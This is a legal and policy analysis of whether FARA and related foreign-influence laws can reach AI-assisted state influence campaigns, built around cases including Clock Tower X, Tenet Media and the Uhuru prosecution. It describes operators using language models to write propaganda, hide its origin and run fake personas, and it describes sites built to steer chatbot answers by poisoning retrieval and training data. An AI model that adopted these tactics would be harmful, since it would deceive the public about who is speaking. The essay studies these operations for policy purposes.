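# Can existing foreign-influence and disclosure law counter AI-driven influence operations by foreign states?

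## What foreign-influence law requires and what an AI-run campaign looks like

Foreign-influence law requires people who work for foreign governments to identify themselves, or punishes them for doing that work in secret. The best-known example is the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA). Under FARA, an "agent" is a person or firm that acts for a "foreign principal", which can be a foreign government, political party, company or individual. Agents must file public details of what they do and label the material they distribute. Britain, Australia and Canada have since passed registration laws, while the European Union has relied more on duties for online platforms.

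Legislators wrote the older laws with lobbyists, publicists and spies in mind. Foreign states now use AI in influence operations, which are organised efforts to change opinion or decisions in another country while hiding who is behind them. In an AI-run campaign, people still give the orders, but AI does much of the writing, video-making, targeting or conversation.

It is hard to say whether existing law can counter such a campaign, because a disclosure law assumes that there is someone the state can order to disclose. The friendly neighbour on the screen may be invented, and the operator who invented her is often in another country. People hired locally may not know who they are working for. In October 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described a research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives appeared to control through an invented identity. Its local employees apparently did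 their research in good faith, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

### The theory behind disclosure

Congress passed FARA in response to foreign propaganda in the United States before the Second World War. It hoped to deter propagandists with what a 1937 House report called a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" (quoted in Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*). The idea was that some would stop rather than identify themselves, while the rest could continue and the public could judge their messages knowing who was paying for them. Officials would not have to rule on whether a message was true, which is a large part of the theory's appeal in a country with strong protection for speech. Congress has amended the Act ten times, most heavily in 1966, and it remains a disclosure statute.

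The Russian state broadcaster RT shows the theory working under good conditions. In 2017 the Justice Department required RT to register under FARA. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Hostile State Disinformation in the Internet Age* stresses that this was not a ban, but many cable outlets dropped the channel afterwards. The satellite operator DirecTV dropped it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and RT then closed its American operation. Registration probably helped, but distributors' decisions ended the service, and the war prompted the last of them. RT was also an easy target for a disclosure law because it had American operations and contracts with American carriers, and had advertised under its own name on Washington buses.

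Disclosure of this kind works only if people see it with the message or soon after. A label on a leaflet meets that condition automatically, but a filing in a government database depends on a journalist, a rival or a platform to find it and pass it on.

### Open advocacy, covert influence and interference

Open advocacy is persuasion with the sponsor's name attached, such as an ambassador's newspaper article or RT's bus advertisements. Covert influence hides the sponsor, though its content may be accurate and many citizens may sincerely agree with it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign that posted complaints about data centres and electricity bills beside links to genuine news stories. The posts were deceptive because they appeared to come from Americans, when the operators were likely in China.

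Interference adds threats, bribery, forgery or fraud, which undermine people's freedom to act or an institution's ability to do its job. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who uploaded status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to the reports, operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that the dissident's public statements broke the law, and forged US county court documents to try to get a platform to take content down.

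Statutes draw these lines differently. Britain's foreign interference offence can cover misrepresentation, so some covert influence counts as interference there. The EU's term, "foreign information manipulation and interference", is defined by coordinated, manipulative behaviour and does not require false content, as Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*.

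Most democracies permit open advocacy by foreign governments, mainly for their own citizens' sake. According to the American Academy's essay, foreign powers have no rights under the First Amendment, so the US government may act against state-sponsored disinformation once it has clearly established the source. But citizens have an interest in hearing what other governments think, and those who agree with a foreign government are entitled to say so. Officials have abused the suspicion of foreign ties before. The essay cites the unconstitutional surveillance of Americans during the Vietnam War, when the government feared foreign involvement in the antiwar movement. Banning open advocacy would also invite retaliatory bans on the broadcasters and cultural institutes that democracies fund abroad.

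### The stages of an AI-run campaign

Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, points to threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors as a glimpse of how foreign adversaries are changing tactics. The view is partial because OpenAI, which publishes some of the most detailed case studies, sees mainly what people type into its own models. The Chinese user's reports described teams working with locally installed models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and OpenAI can see little of a campaign run entirely on such models. The published cases still show how a campaign proceeds from the order to the argument in the replies.

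People do all the important work of commissioning a campaign. The client may be a ministry or a police force, and the supplier is often a business. The data-centre campaign was likely the work of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. A Russian operation described in OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) looked like the work of a marketing company. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has some 1.4 million subscribers, had ChatGPT translate a list of services for unnamed clients and edit proposals for campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious proposal had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign on the ground that anyone had carried out these plans.

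The next step is audience research, which means deciding which groups to address, which grievances to press and which critics to watch. AI is useful for this because the work is largely reading and sorting. The Chinese status reports referred to AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, alongside 300 human operators in a single province. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said the tools can help foreign actors plan operations and pick audiences. But the tools are more a convenience than a necessity. In October 2025 the Chinese user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later the same user returned with a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead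 without ChatGPT's help.

AI has taken over most of the labour of producing content. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines French articles written in the style of press reports and attributed to the Russian operation Storm-1516, and finds evidence that a language model wrote them, including leaked prompts. For the law, AI's language skills may matter more than the volume of text it produces. In 1938, a state that wanted idiomatic English had good reason to hire a writer in America, whom a court could summon. The operators of the data-centre campaign instead wrote their prompts in Chinese and received English. Russian operators described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) told the model to hide any linguistic clue to their origin.

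Even so, the main content of a campaign need not come from AI. That Russian campaign promoted a self-described expert community called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. ChatGPT had generated social media posts pointing to the site. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the institute denied the allegations and that researchers it listed said they were not affiliated with it. OpenAI could not determine how the institute, its apparent representatives in Israel and the operators in Russia were related.

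To publish the content, a campaign needs a persona network, which is a set of false identities run together, each posing as an independent person. The data-centre operators posed as immigrants, students, mothers, clerks and investors living in the United States. Iranian operators invented seven journalists, whose bylines OpenAI traced to nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. AI can draft the biographies, pitches and small talk with little effort, but someone still has to open the accounts and maintain them. The Chinese contractor's work reports discuss at length backup accounts and ways to keep Facebook from noticing the coordination.

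Distribution has been the bottleneck in these campaigns. In the Rybar case, a single prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The most-viewed tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed got 57 from an account with 827, so follower count explains the difference better than the text does. In one update, a Chinese unit counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of the posts drew more than 300 shares or comments. The Iranian articles did better because real editors accepted them, and one of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers. An operation that wants reach must therefore go through someone who already has an audience, such as an editor, an influencer or the owner of a large account.

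The last stage is conversation, in which personas answer real people. The Burke Institute operators generated replies to Substack users, usually asking them to follow the institute's channel. The data-centre operators drafted messages urging a YouTuber to get a former Chinese police officer to talk about American policy failures. These were short exchanges that a person started, but the Chinese company GoLaxy offered sustained persuasion tailored to individual readers, according to documents that leaked in 2025.

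Nobody has yet shown a campaign that runs through all six stages by itself. Schroeder and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous "swarms", meaning groups of AI systems that coordinate, persist and adapt, are conducting influence operations at scale. They expect hybrids first, in which people contribute local knowledge, credibility, access to platforms and judgement. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) describes this division of labour as already common, with AI producing material in bulk and operators choosing, editing and deploying it. *IO Factory* (2026) models a whole AI-enabled campaign, but in a simulated population, and leaves claims about the real world to later validation. For now, disclosure law can still apply to the people involved, mostly those who fund a campaign at the start and those who later distribute its material to their own audiences.

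### Seven kinds of legal tool

Democracies have seven main kinds of law to use against these operations. The kinds overlap, and prosecutors often combine them.

| Kind of tool | What it does | Whom or what it must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Obliges agents to file details of their work for a foreign principal, as FARA and Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS) do. | The agent |
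| Secret-agent crimes | Punish people who act for a foreign government without telling the authorities; the US version, 18 U.S.C. § 951 ("Section 951"), requires notice to the Attorney General. | The agent |
| Labelling | Puts the disclosure on the message, either by naming the sponsor, as FARA does for "informational materials", or by stating that AI made it. | The distributor, or the maker or user of the AI system |
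| Bans on foreign election spending | Forbid foreigners to pay for election campaigning, even openly. | The spender and knowing helpers |
| Interference offences | Punish deceptive, coercive or corrupt conduct for a foreign power, whether or not anyone has registered. | The person responsible |
| Sanctions and seizures | Freeze assets, forbid transactions and take over web domains. | Property, banks and hosting firms |
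| Duties on platforms | Make large platforms assess and reduce risks such as coordinated manipulation, as the EU's Digital Services Act does. | The platform |

An operator abroad can ignore a registration requirement and usually an indictment too. Sanctions and seizures are harder to ignore because they target money and infrastructure. Sanctions also put pressure on helpers in the United States, because an American who knowingly takes money from a sanctioned entity risks a felony charge. Platform duties don't depend on reaching the speaker, because they apply to the platform, which is a company that regulators can locate.

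The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* argues that American law leaves a wide gap. The Justice Department proceeds case by case, using emergency economic powers, money-laundering law and FARA. Several states require automated accounts to identify themselves, which does little against accounts nobody can detect. The EU, by contrast, places duties on platforms and requires labels on AI-generated content. Much of this is persuasive, but the article goes too far when it puts foreign state actors outside the reach of federal election law, because a separate provision bans foreign nationals from spending on American elections. Its complaint does hold in a narrower form, since regulators may struggle to identify an election expense behind free posts about electricity bills.

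### Five questions for any case

How far the law reaches in a particular case depends on the answers to five questions. The data-centre campaign illustrates most of them.

1. Is there a person or firm within reach? FARA applies to agents who act "within the United States", and these operators were likely in China, connecting through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The right person to hold responsible need not be the one who posts. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) considers campaigns in which real people share AI-written text from a coordination hub, and proposes that the hub's operators and funders carry the duty to disclose, leaving individual users free to speak.

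2. Can investigators prove direction by a foreign state? Direction is the link between state and agent that triggers a legal duty, and laws define its strength differently. The usual evidence under FARA is contracts, reporting lines, payments and emails. OpenAI had work reports pointing to provincial clients for the data-centre campaign. For a second Chinese campaign it had police vocabulary and a user who called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters, but it could not establish which institution the operators belonged to. Attribution of that quality is enough to close an account. A criminal court would want a good deal more.

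3. Does the law cover this conduct? FARA's idea of "political activities" is very broad and takes in attempts to influence any section of the American public on US policy. Posts about data centres would probably qualify if an agent in the United States made them for a foreign principal. Elsewhere the answer may depend on whether the operators lied, threatened someone or spent money on an election.

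4. Would disclosure reach the audience in time? The earliest Iranian article that OpenAI found dates from July 2025, and OpenAI published its findings in October 2026, some fifteen months later. Elections leave far less time. A likely AI-generated video attacking the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico appeared the day after early voting began, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

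5. What measure is available, and is anyone in a position to use it? A state may be able to prosecute, impose sanctions, seize a domain or do no more than publish what it knows. Each option needs staff, and the FBI has closed its task force on foreign deception operations, as the Brennan Center for Justice's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) records. Private companies can sometimes move faster. In the campaign against Takaichi, by the operators' own count, platforms removed almost 200 accounts within the first few days.

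## American firms paid by foreign governments: Clock Tower X and Tenet Media

FARA is best suited to cases where a foreign government hires an American company to influence Americans, because the company has an address, a bank account and owners whom a court can summon. Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered as an agent for Israel in September 2025 and set out to influence the answers that AI chatbots give about the country. According to a federal indictment, Tenet Media, a video company in Tennessee, took nearly $10 million from RT without telling its viewers or the government.

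### Who has to register

FARA applies only where there is a foreign principal. According to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, foreign principals include foreign governments, political parties and companies, insurgent groups that the United States has not recognised, and almost anyone outside the country except American citizens whose permanent home is in the United States. A German advertising agency is therefore a foreign principal in its own right, even if it has no political interests.

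Under FARA, an agent is someone who works for a foreign principal as its employee or representative, or who acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of one. "Request" is the least demanding of these conditions, and it widens the Act a good deal. Ordinary agency law requires the principal to have a right to control the agent, but FARA requires less. In a 1982 case about an American committee that raised money for Irish republicans, a federal appeals court asked whether the relationship warranted registration, given that the Act exists to inform the public. The court placed a request somewhere between a command and a plea. Several law firms and nonprofits later urged the Justice Department to narrow the definition, some by adopting the ordinary agency-law definition. The Department declined in the Federal Register (2025) because courts had already read the statute more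 broadly.

The statute also covers a person who acts at the request of an intermediary that a foreign principal finances or directs, wholly or in major part, so a government does not avoid the Act by routing its contract through an agency. But agreeing with a foreign government does not make someone its agent. AIPAC, the best-known pro-Israel lobby in Washington, has not registered. It says that it takes no direction from any foreign government and that Americans fund it, according to *The Eighth Front*, a study of Israel's influence spending by the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of that spending.

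An agent has to register only for certain kinds of work within the United States. The widest category, "political activities", covers work that the agent intends or believes will influence officials or the public on US policy or a foreign government's political interests. The Act also covers publicity agents, public relations advisers and political consultants, people who raise or hand out money for the principal, and people who represent it before federal officials. The duty to register doesn't depend on whether the material is true or how the agent produces it, so a firm that has a language model write its articles is in the same position as one that pays copywriters.

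The exemptions from registration cover a lot of ordinary foreign business, though anyone who claims one has to prove that it applies. Diplomats are exempt while they do diplomatic work, and so are lawyers who represent a disclosed client in court. Scholars, scientists, artists and religious workers are exempt as long as they do no political work for the principal. Private, nonpolitical trade is exempt, even for a state-owned company, unless a foreign government directs the activity or the activity directly promotes that government's political interests. Lobbyists for foreign companies can usually register under the less demanding Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, but not when a foreign government or party is the main beneficiary. Agents of governments whose defence the President deems vital to that of the United States can also be exempt. No government currently has that status, so a firm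 working for Israel has to register just as a firm working for Russia does.

FARA separately excludes American news organisations that are at least 80 per cent American-owned, provided no foreign principal finances them or determines their policies.

### Filing, labels and penalties

An agent must register within ten days of agreeing to act, and may not start work before registering. The firm files its contract, pays $305 for each foreign principal and reports on its activities and finances every six months. Everyone at the firm who does more than clerical work on the account files a short form. Justice Department and FBI officials can inspect the firm's correspondence and payment records, and the public can read the filings online.

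Agents may choose the content of their informational materials, but they must send the Justice Department a copy within 48 hours of distributing them. This deadline covers social media posts, while broadcasts and videos are submitted monthly. Each item must carry a "conspicuous statement" that names the agent and the foreign principal and refers the reader to the Department for more information. On a video, the statement must appear at the start and stay up long enough to read.

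Failing to register is a crime only if it is wilful, which courts generally take to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. A firm that is unsure can pay $96 for the Department's written opinion on a planned contract, so ignorance is a less convincing excuse. Wilful failure to register carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Leaving the label off is only a misdemeanour, punishable by up to six months and $5,000. Where prosecutors cannot prove wilfulness, the Department can still ask a judge to order the firm to register or correct its filings.

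### Clock Tower X's work for Israel

Clock Tower X's filings are on the Justice Department's FARA website under registration number 7649. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) reported that the firm registered on 18 September 2025 for a contract worth $6 million until the end of that year. Israel is the client, but the contract runs through the German branch of Havas, a French advertising group. Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* found a value of $9 million in a filing of 26 December. In June 2026, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a schedule of $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million. The Quincy Institute gives a total of $46.5 million over a year. That matches the filings if the $9 million was added to the original $6 million, although Poulson took it to be an increase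 from $6 million to $9 million.

The original contract required at least 80 per cent of the content to be tailored to Gen Z audiences on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and podcasts, with a minimum of 50 million impressions a month, according to Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's online magazine. The firm also agreed to supply "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT is the name of the models behind ChatGPT, and the phrase appears to mean getting chatbots to describe Israel in terms that suit the client.

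The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war* reported that the contract also used "sentiment movement" among the people reached as a measure of the firm's performance. Another clause required Clock Tower X to place messages with Salem Media, a conservative broadcaster where Parscale is chief strategy officer. Salem and Parscale responded that they do not pay hosts to say anything specific about Israel and that the money was spent on online advertising, according to Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026).

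For the chatbot work, the firm built at least eleven websites, each with its own apparent purpose. Econora covers trade, Justorium covers law and Fact Signal covers fact-checking. Market Brew, a company in which Parscale's firm invests, helped design the content. According to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), the team built an imitation AI platform and tested whether it drew on the sites. They concluded that AI platforms were most likely to pick up text that was well sourced, factual in tone and tightly organised. Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots How to Talk About* (2026) reports that most of the sites get only a few hundred visitors a month, so the plan hardly depends on human readers.

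The legal definitions clearly cover this arrangement. Israel and Havas are both foreign principals, the contract is evidence of direction, and an Ohio company does the work. The articles are political even when their subjects sound dry. Clock Tower X's *The Economic Case for the US-Israel Partnership* (2026), published on Econora, ends with four recommendations for Washington, including one to update the 1985 trade agreement between the two countries.

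The filings identify the client, the intermediary, the price and the staff, and they include copies of the articles. The Department of Justice index lists 38 batches of informational materials from the firm between 29 May and 2 August 2026. The Quincy Institute used the financial reports to trace $13 million to Republican digital strategy firms and other allies of Parscale, including more than $500,000 to a Salem subsidiary for advertisements.

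Clock Tower X's June 2026 filing describes the firm's job as strategic communications, planning and media services for a nationwide campaign against antisemitism. Every monthly entry in the attached schedule reads "Digital Advertising", with no mention of chatbots. The firm submitted the filing on 7 June, five days after the date of the agreement but more than two months into the period the agreement covers.

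The filings also reveal little about the firm's own use of AI. Many links in the February articles end in a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses it supplies. Someone probably used ChatGPT to research or draft the articles, though the tags do not prove that it wrote them. FARA does not require a firm to report such use.

Clock Tower X's websites carry the required label, but it is less clear whether a text-message campaign linked to the firm complies with the law. Since November 2025 Americans have received messages from groups called Friends for Peace and Partners in Peace, some with links to Clock Tower X's websites and videos. Millions of the messages bore the names Emma, Sarah or John. AI wrote the messages and Israel paid for them, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Ynet summarises. The Quincy Institute found that a chatbot company called SparkFire Technologies ran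 the campaign and received over $6 million from Clock Tower X. An anonymous lawyer who specialises in FARA told the institute's magazine that the texts should include a disclaimer. This is only one lawyer's opinion, but it fits the purpose of the Act, because a firm can disclose its contract in Washington without the people it texts learning who paid for the messages.

Publicity has affected some of Israel's other contracts. In April 2025 the public affairs firm SKDK signed a $600,000 deal that included a "bot-based program" to amplify pro-Israel messages on social media. A day after Sludge reported on the program, SKDK said it was dropping the contract and had only done media relations. Another firm, Show Faith by Works, filed a plan to track phones inside churches during worship and send advertisements to their owners. Churches protested, and the founder dropped the tracking, citing security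 concerns.

Clock Tower X has had plenty of publicity too, and its monthly fee has tripled from $1.5 million. When the Washington Examiner asked Parscale about the websites, he replied "You didn't 'uncover' anything", because everything was in the filings. Israel used to be warier of registration. A leaked legal memo from 2018 warned that complying with FARA would damage the reputation of American groups that Israel funded and directed. Disclosure is a weaker deterrent once the client has decided it can tolerate the publicity.

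### Tenet Media and the money from RT

Tenet Media launched in November 2023 as a network of political commentators, several of them already popular on the American right. In September 2024 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment charging two RT employees, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, with conspiring to violate FARA and to launder money. Prosecutors called the company only "U.S. Company-1", but reporters quickly identified it as Tenet. The allegations described below have not been tested at trial.

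According to the indictment, RT sent Tenet about $9.7 million through shell companies abroad, and this money made up some 90 per cent of Tenet's bank deposits. Some of the transfers were labelled as payments for electronics. About $8.7 million of the money went on to the production companies of three commentators. Tenet published nearly 2,000 videos, which drew more than 16 million views on YouTube alone. Many of them were about immigration, inflation and other contested American issues, and had no obvious connection with Russia.

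The commentators were told that their backer was Eduard Grigoriann, a wealthy European financier who did not in fact exist. He was a persona as this report uses the term, but he was invented to reassure the people making the videos, and the audience never needed to hear of him. The deception did not depend on AI, although AI would now make it easier to create a photograph and career history for such a persona and to answer emails promptly in his name.

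On these facts, Tenet should have registered under FARA. RT was the foreign principal and supplied nearly all the money. RT employees edited and posted videos under false names, and they asked for particular coverage. After gunmen attacked a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, Afanasyeva asked the company to blame Ukraine and the United States, although Islamic State had claimed responsibility. The exception for news organisations could not apply to Tenet while a foreign principal was financing it. Even the cover story, that the money came from a private financier living in Europe, should have raised a question about FARA, since such a financier is also a foreign principal.

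Prosecutors did not charge the company, its two founders or any of the commentators. They gave no reason for leaving out the founders, even though the indictment alleges that the founders privately called their backers "the Russians". The decision not to charge the commentators is easier to understand. Several said they were victims of the scheme, and the indictment describes two of them as deceived about the source of the money. It is hard to convict someone of wilfully concealing work for Moscow if they believed a Belgian banker was paying for the show.

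The conspiracy charge allowed prosecutors to charge people in Russia over a scheme carried out in Tennessee, but it has not brought anyone to court. The Justice Department described both defendants, who were RT employees, as at large when it announced the case, and Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. The practical results came from the Treasury, which sanctioned both employees on the day of the announcement, and from YouTube, which removed Tenet's channels. Tenet closed within days, after viewers had been watching for ten months without knowing who was paying.

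### What happens to the label

Tenet's viewers never saw a label because the company never registered, but registration does not guarantee a label either. In *Questionably Legal*, McGregor, Barrett and Kreiss mapped the digital work that seven American consultancies and public relations firms did for four foreign governments. Very little of the content carried the disclosure that the law requires. They could see that the firms had targeted journalists and other influential people, but not exactly how, because FARA disclosures were inconsistent and the technology companies' advertising archives had gaps. Seven firms are too few to estimate how often foreign agents in general leave out the disclosure. But the study covered lawful work for foreign governments, so secret operators are not the only ones whose content lacks labels.

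Clock Tower X's disclosure was better on its websites. The Washington Examiner and Poulson both found the same statement on every site they examined, naming Clock Tower X as the distributor and Israel as its client. But the statement is in the footer, below a brand that looks independent, and many people do not read that far.

When people repost this material, a link still leads to the labelled page, but a screenshot, a quoted paragraph or a clip from the middle of a video can easily lose the label. The person reposting it usually has no duty to put the label back, because sharing something out of conviction does not make anyone an agent. Paid influencers are more likely to count as agents, since payment and instructions are good evidence of direction. In 2025 a firm called Bridges Partners ran a $900,000 programme for Israel to pay 14 to 18 influencers. None of the influencers had registered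 when the Quincy Institute published its study. The institute and the advocacy group Public Citizen had asked the Justice Department in November 2025 to make the firm disclose the influencers' names.

AI rewriting has a similar effect, though the legal duty depends on who does it. If Clock Tower X uses AI to turn one article into fifty, it has to label and file all fifty. If an unconnected blogger has a chatbot paraphrase the article, the law doesn't require a label on the new version. FARA's filing rule covers material that the agent intends to circulate among two or more people. This fits a mass text campaign, but it is less clear how the rule applies when an AI system writes a different reply to each person.

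The chatbot answers that Israel is paying to influence are the hardest case. A chatbot can draw on a website in two ways. It may search the web when someone asks a question, then write an answer from the pages it finds and link to them. A user who follows the link can scroll down to the label. Alternatively, the developer may have included the page in the large body of text used to train the model. The page then slightly influences the model's later answers, and there is no link to follow. Software that prepares web pages for training commonly strips out menus and footers, which would remove a label at the bottom of the page.

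Journalists have tried to find out whether any of this works. Some of the tests concern a second Israeli-funded project, the Hanover Institute, described in 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. Hanover's articles have no bylines, and its website promises a disclosure at the foot of every page. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, credits Politico with finding that chatbots cited Hanover's articles. But Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* attributes those tests to Piro, the advertising agency Israel hired for the project, which would make them much less independent.

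| Who reported the test | Whose sites | Chatbots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Clock Tower X | ChatGPT | Did not cite the sites |
| Washington Examiner | Clock Tower X | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Did not cite the sites |
| Drop Site | Clock Tower X | Perplexity, Microsoft Copilot | Cited the sites |
| Calcalist, crediting Politico | Hanover Institute | ChatGPT, Perplexity | Cited the site |
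| Novara Media | Hanover Institute | ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity | Did not use the site |

These spot checks show that the material can get into a chatbot's answer, but not how often it does, because answers vary with the wording of the question and the day. Parscale's team told Axios that it was seeing success but declined to provide data. Drop Site concludes that the campaign is working, based on its own analysis of chatbot answers and training data, which disinformation experts reviewed. The campaign may be getting its material cited, but showing that it had changed anyone's opinion would take different evidence. Axios notes that the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of Israel rose from 53 to 60 per cent in a year.

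In one of Drop Site's examples, its reporters asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. The chatbot answered "Yes", and the top source it listed was Allyvia.org, one of Clock Tower X's sites. Nothing in that name suggests a foreign government. The label was on the website, but a user would have had to open the source and read to the end to find it.

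Perplexity had no duty to pass the label on. FARA requires an agent to label what it transmits, and a chatbot company does not become an agent by indexing a website that a foreign government paid for. A prosecutor might argue that Clock Tower X is responsible for the missing label, since the Act also covers an agent who causes material to be transmitted and the contract was for results in chatbot conversations. That argument would be weak, because the chatbot writes its own text from many sources and Clock Tower X doesn't control the wording or whether the chatbot uses its pages.

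New regulations could help with part of the problem. The Justice Department last amended its FARA regulations in 2007, when social media was young. It asked for comments on a revision in December 2021 and proposed new rules on exemptions, definitions and digital labels in January 2025. According to the law firm Covington, the Department announced in August 2026 that it was considering a final rule that would adopt "many, but not all" of those proposals and clarify the labelling of digital media. The notice gave no publication date, and the Department had not said when it would decide, according to FARA.us (2026), a legal information site. The 2007 regulations remain in force until a final rule replaces them.

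A digital rule would be most useful if it specified whether a footer is conspicuous enough on a long web page and how an agent should fit the statement into a text message. Only Congress could require chatbot companies to repeat the statement, because the Department's regulations must stay within the statute, and the statute puts the duty on agents.

A firm that uses AI for a foreign state therefore has the same duties as any other firm, but those duties cover only what the firm distributes. They also depend on evidence that a foreign principal asked for the work. Clock Tower X disclosed its contract, and Tenet's backers left records of bank transfers and messages. Such evidence is much harder to find when a government finds Americans who already agree with it and will help for little or no money.

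## The Uhuru case: foreign direction and free speech

The African People's Socialist Party, based in Florida, campaigns against colonialism and is part of the Uhuru movement. Its leaders say they already shared Moscow's views when Aleksandr Ionov, a Russian activist, first contacted them. Between 2015 and 2022 they accepted trips, modest sums and a long series of requests from Ionov, who was working with the FSB, Russia's security service. In September 2024 a jury in Tampa convicted three of the leaders and a former member of conspiring to act as Russian agents without notifying the government. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions on 5 August 2026. An AI persona could now do much of the work that Ionov did in person, by phone and by text message.

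### Seven years of requests

According to Chief Judge William Pryor (2026) in *United States of America versus Augustus C. Romain, Jr*, Ionov, who directed the Anti-Globalization Movement of Russia, offered party members an expenses-paid trip to Russia in May 2015. The party's founder and chairman, Omali Yeshitela, accepted. Soon Ionov's group and Penny Hess, another party leader, were in touch almost every day. In July, Ionov told Hess that he needed a draft petition to the United Nations about genocide against African people in the United States. He explained that his own group could sign only as a supporter because "we're not exactly black". He wanted the draft "ASAP", and he later asked the party to post the petition on the White House website and change.org. Hess said she would make it happen.

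Yeshitela went back to Moscow for a conference, and Hess sent him press coverage reporting that a charity founded by Vladimir Putin had funded it. After the trip, Yeshitela told party members that Ionov's group was clearly an "instrument of Russian government" and added, "This does not disturb us." His statement was very useful to prosecutors because it showed that the party's leaders knew whom they were dealing with.

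Ionov gave far less than the millions that RT sent to Tenet Media. He gave $500 in 2015 and then $7,000 of a promised $12,000 for a four-city protest tour about genocide. His colleagues asked for links, locations and attendance figures, and Yeshitela understood that Ionov had to justify the spending to someone. At trial, an FBI agent described evidence that an FSB officer, Yegor Popov, had supplied the money.

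The party also published what Ionov's group requested. In 2016 it posted two articles about Russians detained in America and a statement supporting the Russian Olympic team. Yeshitela later recorded a video congratulating the Donetsk People's Republic, a Russian-backed breakaway region of Ukraine, and Ionov forwarded it to Popov. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ionov asked for an official statement of support. Yeshitela responded with YouTube videos about Russia's "defensive war", one of them promoted with the line "APSP stands with Putin".

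In March 2022 Ionov accused Meta, the owner of Facebook, of allowing calls for violence against Russians. At his request, the party organised protests in Silicon Valley and San Francisco. He also approached Augustus Romain, who had left the party in 2018 and founded the Black Hammer Party. Ionov sent Romain the banners to print, booked flights and hotels for Romain's group, and asked for plenty of photographs and video to pass to the Russian media.

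### Section 951 and the split verdict

Prosecutors relied on Section 951, which makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General. The maximum sentence is ten years. Congress passed the first version in the Espionage Act of 1917. The current text defines an agent as "an individual who agrees to operate within the United States" under the "direction or control" of a foreign government or one of its officials. Diplomats and anyone engaged in a "legal commercial transaction" are exempt.

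Unlike FARA, Section 951 does not apply to people who work for foreign companies or private individuals. But it covers any act, even one that is neither political nor otherwise illegal. Registering under FARA is one way to give the notice it requires.

A grand jury charged Yeshitela, Hess and fellow party member Jesse Nevel with violating Section 951, and charged all four defendants with conspiring to violate it. The trial jury acquitted on the first charge and convicted on the second. *US court upholds 'Foreign Agents Registration' law conviction* (2026), in the socialist newsweekly The Militant, calls this contradictory and also mistakes the statute for FARA. The combination is odd but lawful, because a conspiracy consists of an agreement to commit a crime and some step towards it, and prosecutors need not prove that anyone completed the crime. Juries do not give reasons, but the jurors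 may have believed that the defendants agreed to take direction while doubting that the later acts resulted from it.

The judge sentenced the three party members to three years' probation and Romain to five. The three also received 300 hours of community service, according to ABC Action News' *The Uhuru 3 sentenced to probation and community service, no prison*. Their probation ended early, according to *Uhuru 3 win early termination of probation* in The Burning Spear, the party's newspaper. Ionov, Popov and a second FSB officer, charged with the same conspiracy, remain at large.

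### Why the free-speech defence failed

The defendants argued that the government had prosecuted them for lawful political speech. Their lawyer Leonard Goodman called it a novel case and pointed out that nobody had accused them of conspiring to spy or destroy property, as reported in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Political activists seek landmark free speech ruling in novel case* (2026). The appeals court's answer runs as follows:

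1. The First Amendment applies, because the indictment listed articles, conferences and public statements among the acts that furthered the conspiracy.
2. Section 951 is content-neutral. It covers everyone who acts under a foreign government's direction, whichever government it is and whatever the message.
3. Courts therefore apply "intermediate scrutiny", a moderately demanding test. A law passes if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.
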